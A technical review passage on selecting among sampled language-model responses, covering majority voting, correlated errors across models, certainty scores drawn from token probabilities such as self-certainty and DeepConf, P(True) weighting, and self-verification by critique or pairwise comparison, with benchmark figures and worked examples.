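*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question on the US law school admission test. On an official test of 77 questions, leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions. Their few errors also appeared in all five samples, so voting could not correct them. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and replaced no correct ones. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of those questions, and voting raised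 their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one small model, voting corrected 98 answers but replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

A similar pattern appears in agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looked at hard tasks on which an agent took nearly the same steps every time. The agent failed in 52 of 61 such cases, though only about 70% of those failures were real errors rather than faults in the scoring. The study defined hard tasks as those that most of its models failed, so a high failure rate is unsurprising.

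On exams like these, voting probably doesn't cause the harm that Bahuguna measured, because a strong model's most common answer is usually right. But strong models still repeat their errors across samples, so voting corrects few of them. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Voting could again do harm on many questions if the problems are as hard for those models as GPQA Diamond is for small models.

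### Different models, same mistakes

Voting across several models may not help if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each, and each model answered once at temperature zero. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

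The 87% is hard to interpret without knowing the figure expected by chance. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Some of the hardest questions were also faulty or unanswerable, for example because they referred to a document the models didn't have.

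Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not help. The vote lost to the best model partly because the weakest, which scored 57.7%, had an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence for their claim that the group as a whole knew the answers.

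More direct evidence of shared errors comes from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, who found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times the number expected if the models failed independently. Some of that excess must come from questions that are hard for any model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

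Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The two findings are compatible because the 87% covers only models that had already answered wrongly, with just three wrong options to choose from, while the 9.6% covers open-ended questions, including ones that Llama got right. A second model can therefore expose many of the first one's errors, especially if it is stronger and the answer is open-ended.

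### Typical responses in open text

In open-ended writing, the shared fault may be blandness instead of error. Suppose a user says that her laptop overheats and shuts down during video calls. Four of five sampled responses give the usual advice to close other programs, clean the vents and install updates. The fifth points out that the trouble occurs only on calls, correctly suggests that the blurred video background is overloading the processor, and explains how to turn off the blur.

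Let the similarity between any two ordinary responses be 0.7, and between an ordinary response and the unusual one 0.3.

| Response | Similarities to the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary one | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.60 |
| The unusual one | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 |

MBR decoding returns one of the ordinary responses. A vote on the main suggestion would do the same, as would a model that correctly followed an instruction to pick the most consistent response.

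More samples don't help the unusual response. Let $q$ be the probability of a response of the unusual kind, $a$ the similarity between two responses of the same kind, and $b$ the similarity between two of different kinds. With many samples, the average similarities are

$$\text{ordinary: } (1-q)\,a + q\,b \qquad\qquad \text{unusual: } q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

The first minus the second is $(1-2q)(a-b)$. As long as responses of the same kind are more alike ($a > b$), the unusual kind wins only if $q$ is above one-half, which would make it the majority. The difference does not depend on the quality of either kind. An LLM judge used as the utility could still favor the unusual response if it recognized good advice that the ordinary responses lacked, but it would then be judging quality as well as similarity.

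This argument establishes what the rule does, but not how much originality or useful detail it loses in practice. The closest evidence is indirect and does not measure originality. Universal self-consistency did worse than a random pick when only one of five programs was correct, and choosing summaries for detail instead of consistency raised their ROUGE scores.

For factual questions, the typical response is often what the user wants. If the fifth response had instead invented a manufacturer's recall of that laptop, its similarity scores could be exactly the same, and it would lose for the same reason. A model that invents details often invents different ones each time, while facts it has learned well tend to recur. The high AUROC that Tan and colleagues found for errors that vary between samples supports this, although they were detecting errors, not choosing between responses. Choosing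 a typical response does not protect against a false claim that the model makes every time.

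## Scoring responses by the model's own token probabilities

Voting, MBR decoding and universal self-consistency all compare responses with one another. A system can also score each response separately, using the token probabilities the model computed while generating it. If the model assigned low probabilities to many tokens in one response and high probabilities throughout another, the second seems the better choice.

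### Four ways to measure certainty

Let $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the probability of token $y_i$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The simplest score for a response of $n$ tokens is its average log-probability:

$$\text{AvgLogP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

AvgLogP averages the token log-probabilities because a sum would fall with every extra token and so favour short responses. Perplexity, $\exp(-\text{AvgLogP})$, is the same quantity on another scale, so it ranks responses in the same order, with lower values meaning more confidence. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average log-probability is −0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41, about as uncertain as an even choice among 1.4 tokens.

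Both use only the probability of the token that the software happened to draw. Other scores use the whole distribution over the vocabulary. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the entropy at that position is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability, so a selector prefers responses with low average entropy. Self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues propose, measures how far each distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely:

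$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\,(V p_{ij})$$

It is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit. The table compares the scores at a single position, using an invented four-token vocabulary.

| Probabilities | Log-probability of top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
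| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | −0.69 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

The top token has the same probability in the first two rows, but self-certainty is three times as high in the second because two of the tokens are much less likely. In the last row, two tokens have almost equal probabilities, yet self-certainty is the highest in the table. The score depends on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens, and much less on whether it strongly favors one of the likely ones. That may be an advantage in text, since a model can give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities without being uncertain about its argument.

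The formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, $1/V$. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so nearly all of the score comes from tokens with practically no chance of being drawn. In terms of logits $z_j$, self-certainty at one position is

$$\log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} \; - \; \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j \; - \; \log V$$

When one token dominates, the first term is close to the highest logit, so self-certainty is roughly the gap between the highest and average logits, minus a constant.

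### Picking the most certain response

Kang and colleagues first compared the scores by testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of questions released after the model. They used each score to pick one response from sets of 4 to 64. Beyond 16 samples, accuracy kept improving only when they picked by self-certainty. It rose from 20.9% with 8 samples to 22.0% with 32, while accuracy with perplexity fell from 20.4% to 18.3%.

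Length is one likely reason. On these questions, every score except self-certainty tended to be higher for longer responses, and longer responses to reasoning problems are more often wrong. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer. Kang and colleagues attribute many of these to the model repeating itself, and repeated text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Their accuracy comparison leaves out responses with no readable answer, so perplexity would probably do worse without that filter than these figures suggest.

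They then tested self-certainty on three more benchmarks. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples, or 32 for LiveBench-Math. Borda voting, in the last row, weights each vote by the response's self-certainty rank.

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 12.23% | 84.00% | 47.96% | 39.88% |
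| First readable answer | 17.66% | 82.08% | 49.09% | 42.93% |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32% | 87.81% | 51.96% | 45.10% |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01% | 88.90% | 56.70% | 45.83% |
| Majority vote | 26.25% | 90.99% | 63.40% | 50.42% |
| Borda vote ($p = 1.2$) | 26.69% | 90.95% | 64.10% | 50.85% |

Greedy decoding is a misleading baseline here because the other methods can skip a response with no readable answer. On LiveBench-Math, just taking the first readable answer achieves more than half of self-certainty's gain over greedy decoding. On MATH, self-certainty scored 7.6 points higher than taking the first readable answer, and a majority vote scored 14.3 points higher.

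With 8 samples, USC matched self-certainty almost exactly on the three mathematics benchmarks and was 1.6 points behind on CRUXEval-O. With 64 samples, USC's accuracy fell from 87.32% to 85.65% on GSM8K and from 43.78% to 41.25% on CRUXEval-O. On MATH, the 64 responses were often too long to fit in one prompt.

The published version of the paper adds two reward models. With 64 samples, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored 95.15% on GSM8K, well ahead of every other method, but its 48.61% on CRUXEval-O was below majority voting. A smaller outcome reward model scored below majority voting on both benchmarks (89.91% and 39.62%).

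A selector used on its own is better suited to writing code, since a simple vote can't compare programs. The next table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 18.14% | 52.12% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.12% | 52.12% |
| USC, 8 samples | 18.99% | 54.48% |
| Self-certainty, 8 samples | 21.21% | 54.74% |
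| Self-certainty, 64 samples | 21.90% | 55.43% |

The gains over a random sample are 3 to 4 points. With the stronger model and 8 samples, self-certainty and USC are practically tied.

### Why certainty might go with correctness

Kang and colleagues suggest that an early mistake makes a model less certain about everything that follows. One of their examples compares two sampled solutions to $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$. The wrong one factors the equation as $(x-4)(x-4) = 0$, and the right one uses the quadratic formula. Average self-certainty was 14.49 for the wrong solution and 17.02 for the right one, even though the wrong solution's later steps followed from its first. Perplexity slightly favoured the wrong solution.

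They also prove a result about training. Suppose a training step nudges the logits to raise the log-probability of a target token, whose current probability is $p_y$. To first order, self-certainty at that position rises exactly when

$$p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first distribution in the four-token table, the sum is 0.52. Reinforcing the token at 0.7 therefore raises self-certainty, while reinforcing one at 0.1 lowers it at first. Training on correct solutions will tend to make a model more certain where it already favours the correct token. But the theorem holds for any target token, including a wrong one, so it links a model's certainty to the tokens it was trained on, whether or not they were correct.

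### Weighting the votes

On questions with short answers, self-certainty alone does worse than a plain vote, but the two can be combined. Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ responses by self-certainty, with rank 1 for the most certain, and give the response at rank $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its final answer. They call this Borda voting, after the Borda count, an election method that awards points by rank. At $p = 0$ it is a plain majority vote, and as $p$ grows, the most certain response increasingly decides the result alone.

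One example in the paper is to find the price of 16 glasses if a glass costs \$5 but every second one costs 60% of that. The correct answer is \$64. Of six responses, the most certain gives 12.5, which comes from pricing each glass at 60% of the one before. The next two give 64. The three least certain give 50, which comes from pricing the first glass at \$5 and every other glass at \$3. With $p = 1$, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, from most to least certain. The table shows the total votes for each answer at several values of $p$.

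| $p$ | 12.5 | 64 | 50 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12.5 |

The right answer wins only if $p$ is between roughly 0.5 and 2.5. As a rule of thumb, Kang and colleagues recommend 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more, which would select a wrong answer in this example. They advise tuning $p$ on a few hundred questions from the task, which requires knowing the answers to those questions.

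The gains over a plain vote were small. With $p = 1.2$, they were 0.7 points on MATH and 0.4 on both LiveBench-Math and CRUXEval-O, with no gain on GSM8K. On MATH, $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$ also beat the plain vote, so the improvement there doesn't depend on setting $p$ to exactly 1.2. Raising $p$ to 2 lowered accuracy to 60.02%.

The results were similar with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the middle difficulty level of MATH. In a single run with 64 samples, self-certainty alone scored 84.08%, a plain vote 87.62% and Borda voting 88.06%.

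The choice of certainty score matters less for voting than for picking a single response. On the hardest MATH questions, a plain vote scored 37.99%. The best Borda vote scored 39.43% with self-certainty and 39.35% with the Gini score (the sum of squared token probabilities), from one run each.

How the scores are combined in the vote matters much more. Adding up the self-certainty of all responses that share an answer scored 63.51% on MATH with 64 samples, about the same as a plain vote. Averaging it instead scored 32.94%, far worse than picking a response at random. An answer that appears only once can have a high average if that one response has unusually high self-certainty, whereas a popular answer's average stays near the middle. More samples produce more answers that appear only once, and averaging did get worse as samples were added, falling from 46.92% with eight samples to 32.94%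 with 64.

### Looking for the weakest passage

An average over a long response can hide a short stretch of low certainty. If a 20,000-token response has a certainty of 10 for 2,000 tokens in the middle and 16 for the rest, the average is still 15.4. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, propose DeepConf, which scores parts of a response separately. They noticed that certainty often drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and that mistakes tend to follow.

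Their certainty for one token is a shortened version of self-certainty that uses only the $k$ most probable candidates:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{i(j)}$$

where $p_{i(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest probability at position $i$. They average this over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and derive three scores for the whole response:

- the lowest window average;
- the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages;
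- the tail score, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

DeepConf then keeps only the most certain 10% or 90% of responses and takes a certainty-weighted vote among them. Fu and colleagues tested it with 512 responses per question, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 4,096. The table gives accuracy for a plain vote and then for a vote among the top 10% by tail score. BRUMO and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and DeepSeek-8B is a small Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

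| Benchmark | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% → 93.3% | 85.3% → 89.4% | 96.7% → 97.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3% → 87.4% | 80.1% → 80.2% | 97.0% → 99.9% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2% → 93.3% | 93.3% → 91.2% | 86.7% → 89.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6% → 83.9% | 63.3% → 62.9% | 92.9% → 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5% → 74.0% | 72.2% → 72.5% | – |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 cases, and the average change across all 14 was a gain of 2.3 points. Nearly half of the combined gain came from one model on one competition. Repeating the draws removes most of the sampling noise, but a competition like AIME still has only 30 problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to wrong responses that the model generated with very high confidence, and suggest keeping 90% of the responses as the safer choice.

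Most of the accuracy gain comes from the filter. Weighting the votes by average certainty, without dropping any, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Long responses to the same question tend to have similar averages, so the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain vote.

A second version saves computation by stopping weak responses early. It first generates 16 complete responses and sets a threshold from their lowest window averages. It then abandons any new response when the average of its current window drops below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight. With the strict threshold, this version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete responses, and accuracy stayed level or rose in most cases.

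Later tests of DeepConf have been less favourable. *Confidence Geometry* reports that its scores barely changed the vote with 128 responses, except when the filter kept only 10% of them, or about 13 responses, compared with 51 in the original experiments. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepConf on five reasoning models with 256 responses per question. Keeping the top 10% by tail score raised average accuracy from 78.71% to 79.29%, but keeping the top 10% by weakest windows lowered it to 77.51%.

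The early-stopping version did worse in their tests. With the strict threshold, it scored 76.89% using 17.6% of the full vote's compute, while a plain vote among 32 responses scored 78.27% using 12.5%. The threshold may be part of the problem, since the top tenth of 16 responses is only one or two.

The window size must also suit the task. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points out that a response shorter than the window has only one window, so its lowest score is its average. Longer responses have more windows and so more chances of a low score, which should make this method favor shorter responses. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows for problems with shorter solutions.

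### Easy questions or right answers?

Kang and colleagues use histograms to show that correct responses have higher self-certainty, but the histograms pool responses from many questions, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were easy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two questions with ten responses each. On the first, nine are right and all ten score 1. On the second, one is right and all ten score 0. The score has an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty responses, but it is constant within each question, so it doesn't separate right responses from wrong ones there.

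To separate the two abilities, they sampled 512 responses to each of 258 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The first column of figures below gives the within-question AUROC of self-certainty, computed from the 20 most probable tokens. The second gives the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average self-certainty. The last gives the within-question AUROC of a simpler score, the average log-probability of the top token.

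| Model | Right or wrong response, self-certainty | Easier or harder question, self-certainty | Right or wrong response, top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.471 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.528 |

For all five models, self-certainty predicted which questions were easy better than it predicted which responses were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was barely better than chance at choosing between responses. The top token's probability was no better than chance for four of the five models, which supports Kang and colleagues' preference for scores that use more of the distribution. The logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the twentieth highest, did as well as self-certainty, with averages of 0.615 and 0.740.

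Part of the difference between the two abilities comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count toward the comparison of questions but can't be used to compare responses. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the figure for questions fell from 0.733 to 0.661, while the figure for responses stayed at 0.615. The remaining difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the responses would have given 0.797, because about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses come from different questions.

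In Kang and colleagues' data, average self-certainty fell steadily from the easiest MATH questions to the hardest, for both correct and incorrect responses, which hints at the same thing.

The logit gap also reflects question difficulty early in the response. Over the first 1,000 tokens, it distinguished easier from harder questions almost as well as over the whole response (0.723 against 0.740), but its within-question AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. Over the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.626, and removing the final answer from those tokens made no real difference.

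Zhou and colleagues use the early signal to decide how many responses to sample for each question. Their method samples until 32 responses have sufficiently certain openings, or until it reaches 256 responses, and then weights the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens. It scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a 256-response vote, and used 17.6% as many tokens. A plain vote among 32 responses scored less than half a point below the 256-response vote, so most of the reduction in tokens doesn't require a certainty score. The method scored about 1.3 points higher than the 32-response vote and used 40% more tokens.

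### Certainty about wording

Much of the variation in certainty scores has little to do with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that average self-certainty was 11.7 for words, 15.3 for punctuation and formatting, 16.4 for mathematical symbols and 19.5 for digits. The pattern held for every model. If a tenth of a response's tokens were digits instead of words, its average would rise by about 0.8, whether or not the digits were right.

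Spelling has a similar effect. When a word takes two tokens, self-certainty averages 12.2 for the first and 18.2 for the second, probably because the first token leaves few ways to finish the word.

Correcting for the noise that token types add improves the score only a little and doesn't make it a strong signal. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight improved the within-question AUROC of the logit gap by 0.01 to 0.02 for four of the five models. Leaving out digits and a few unclassifiable tokens raised it by less than 0.01 on average.

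Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested more directly whether certainty depends on the logic of a response. They sampled ten responses per question from three small models on five reasoning benchmarks. They then picked the most certain response using self-certainty, log-probability or entropy, after damaging the reasoning in several ways:

- They hid all earlier steps from the model while it scored each step, and in a harsher version hid the question as well.
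- They shuffled the sentences into a random order.
- They cut off the later part of the response.
- They had another model reword each step separately.
- They computed the scores with a model of only half a billion parameters, too weak to follow the reasoning.

The accuracy of the selected responses usually changed little, though it fell more often than it rose. Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly measure fluency and familiar phrasing. The paper's text and tables give different accuracies for some of the same tests, so only the general direction is reliable.

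A small drop in accuracy after truncation is weak evidence that short openings are enough if the full score barely beats a random draw, because accuracy then can't fall much even when truncation makes the score useless. The truncation test used Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where the model solves nearly every problem and almost any selector would do well. This may be why short openings seemed sufficient there, while Zhou and colleagues found that on harder questions, openings carried no information about which response was right.

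The masking test still makes it hard to believe that certainty measures whether an argument is valid. A model that can't see the previous step can't tell whether the next one follows from it, yet selecting by its scores worked nearly as well. The quadratic equation example shows that an early error can lower certainty later in the response, but selection doesn't usually seem to depend on this.

Kim and Kim also tried to isolate the logical part by subtracting half of the masked score from the ordinary one. They report a small improvement over self-certainty in the text, but a table in the paper shows slightly lower accuracy on all five benchmarks.

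### Why a weak signal can improve a vote but not replace it

Zhou and colleagues used self-certainty both to pick a single response and to weight votes, with the same 256 responses per question. Picking the most certain response scored 73.85%, a plain vote scored 78.71%, and a vote weighted by self-certainty rank scored 79.63%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives 100 responses to each of three questions. The certainty scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, with a slightly higher mean for right responses, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.615. The weighted vote uses ranks with $p = 1$. The last three columns give the chance of returning the right answer.

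| Right responses | Most common wrong answer | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Most certain response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 100% | 100% | about 87% |
| 40 | 44 | 0% | about 85% | about 65% |
| 20 | 60 | 0% | 0% | about 41% |

On the first question, the right answer has such a large lead that no plausible set of weights could overturn it. Picking the most certain response ignores that lead and relies on the single highest score, which belongs to a wrong response about one time in eight.

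The weights help on the second question, where a right response has an average rank of about 57 out of 100 and a wrong one about 46. Each right vote therefore counts for roughly a quarter more than a wrong one, enough to overturn a wrong answer's narrow lead. Errors in the individual scores also tend to cancel, because the result depends on the sum of dozens of scores.

Choosing the most certain response works best on the third question, where the vote is bound to fail. The best method overall therefore depends on how common each kind of question is. If 85% of questions are like the first, 5% like the second and 10% like the third, the plain vote scores 85%, the weighted vote about 89% and the most certain response about 82%. Choosing the most certain response may work less well with real scores than with scores drawn from bell curves, since Kang and colleagues warn that some responses have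 spuriously high self-certainty.

Weighting should help more when the signal is stronger, and the results fit this. When Zhou and colleagues weighted votes by the logit gap over the last 500 tokens, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.3 points for the three models with the highest within-question AUROC. For Gemma 4-26B and GPT-OSS-20B, it changed by 0.1 points or less. Five models are too few to establish a rule. Smaller experiments can easily miss gains of this size, which may be why Althoubi found no significant benefit in any of 280 combinations with eight samples each.

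A weighted vote's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the certainty score. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth is right with a score of 2. The score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, yet the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. It would also win if the five scores were shuffled at random among the responses.

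## Asking the model to grade its own answers

Token probabilities mostly reflect how a response is worded. We can check whether it is right more directly by showing it to the model that wrote it and asking. Researchers have tried reading the probability the model assigns to a one-word verdict, having the model write a critique and a score, and showing it several responses side by side. The table lists how many extra model calls each procedure needs for $N$ responses.

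| Procedure | Extra calls | With 16 responses | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | $N$ | 16 | one token |
| Written critique, $V$ times each | $NV$ | 16 per repeat | a critique |
| Knockout tournament | $N - 1$ | 15 | a comparison |
| Every pair once | $N(N-1)/2$ | 120 | a comparison |
| Random groups of four, $M$ rounds | $MN/4$ | 4 per round | a comparison of four |

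### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next token. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. P(True) was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models did better. But models tended to find their own samples more plausible, which made the task harder. Their judgement improved when they were first shown several of their other samples.

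Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use P(True) to weight votes. If $c_i$ is the confidence score of response $i$ and $a_i$ its answer, their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\,\tilde{c}_i, \qquad \tilde{c}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ controls the weights, not the sampling. A very high $T$ makes all votes nearly equal, and a $T$ near zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident response. In the fence example, suppose the three responses that answer 6 have P(True) of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the one that answers 7 has 0.90, and the one that answers 5 has 0.30. At $T = 1$, the answer 6 wins with 58% of the weight. At $T = 0.2$, the answer 7 wins with 63%.

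Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 on four benchmarks. CISC with ten responses was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6 on average, a reduction of 46%. With five, it matched a plain vote with 8.4, a reduction of 41%. When both methods used ten responses, CISC was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, and when both used five, it was 1.6% more accurate. A plain vote improves slowly after the first few responses, so it needs many more to make up a small difference.

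P(True) also takes very little extra compute. The software can reuse its stored computations for the question and response, so it processes only about 20 more prompt tokens and generates one token.

The table compares P(True) with three other confidence scores, with results averaged over all models and benchmarks. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The next column gives the within-question AUROC as a percentage.

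| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong | Samples saved at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for weighting votes, probably because a score can be well calibrated, or have a high AUROC across questions, by separating easy questions from hard ones. P(True) was the best at comparing responses to the same question, but it was only about three points better than token probabilities, which need no extra prompt.

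The weights need some tuning, and Taubenfeld and colleagues set $T$ for each model using a tenth of the questions, with known answers. None of their models was a reasoning model, and Althoubi later found no significant gain from confidence weights. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Marina and colleagues found that their trained ranking model did better than CISC at most sample sizes.

### Written critiques

A model can also reason about a response before judging it. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) did this on a large scale with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*.

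1. Sample 200 responses to the question.
2. Check each response 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. Score each response by its share of "correct" verdicts.
4. If the top three scores are within five percentage points and the answers differ, compare those responses in pairs, 100 times per pair. Otherwise, return the highest scorer.

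The table gives the number of questions answered correctly, from a single run.

| Method | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

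Having the model check its own answers did better than voting on all four benchmarks, though on MATH the whole gain came from the final comparisons. Many wrong MATH responses also had high scores, and the top three averaged nearly 90%.

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 responses was right and 124 gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have picked that wrong answer. When the model checked the responses, the right one passed 98% of its checks, and no wrong answer scored above 76%.

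Zhao and colleagues also found that, on questions with at least one correct response, checking became more accurate as the number of samples grew. They suggest that a larger set is more likely to include a correct response with a clear, complete argument, which is easier to recognize.

The full procedure costs around \$650 per question, with 10,000 checks of about 13,000 tokens each. Dropping weak responses after ten checks reduces this to about \$200. Using a cheaper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, for the checks reduces it to \$12. With Flash as the checker, the system still beat a vote on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, but solved four fewer MATH problems.

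### More checks or more samples?

A fair comparison has to count the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the cost of $S$ responses with $V$ checks each as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a response. If they are equally long, 16 responses with eight checks each cost as much as a vote among 144 responses.

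The table shows how much more compute checking needed than voting, first to match voting's best accuracy and then to beat it.

| Model and benchmark | To match voting | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained checker, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained checker, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
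| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |

Singhi and colleagues trained the two small models on critiques written by GPT-4o, which could see the correct solutions, so these models are not purely evaluating themselves. The other models checked their own responses without special training, and their gains were small, at about two questions or fewer on each test (128 MATH problems, 64 GPQA questions and 30 AIME problems).

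Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, choosing answers with the trained Llama checker solved up to 30% more problems than voting. When compute is limited, though, Singhi and colleagues recommend voting, and checking only once extra votes no longer help. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this advice. On AIME, a vote among 10,000 responses was no more accurate than a vote among 50, so improving accuracy required a different way of choosing.

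### Comparing responses side by side

When a model grades responses one at a time, it often gives most of them top marks. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which 12 of 16 solutions scored 10 out of 10. The selected solution was too slow to pass the tests. When the model compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct solution with a faster algorithm.

Their method shows the model two responses and asks it to score each from 1 to 10. A response's rating is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference in scores, so winning 9 to 2 counts seven times as much as winning 6 to 5. The first comparisons ensure that every response is compared with some others. Later ones pair responses with similar ratings, as in a Swiss chess tournament. With 16 responses, the method uses 16 to 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

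GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, when it graded solutions separately and 73.3% when it compared them in pairs. On the HMMT math competition, comparing pairs added 10 percentage points, or three problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better with paired comparisons on 300 reported bugs in real software. It wrote eight fixes for each bug, then chose one using only the bug description and the code changes. The first fix worked 26.3% of the time, the fix with the highest separate grade 28.3%, and the winner of the paired comparisons 33.3%.

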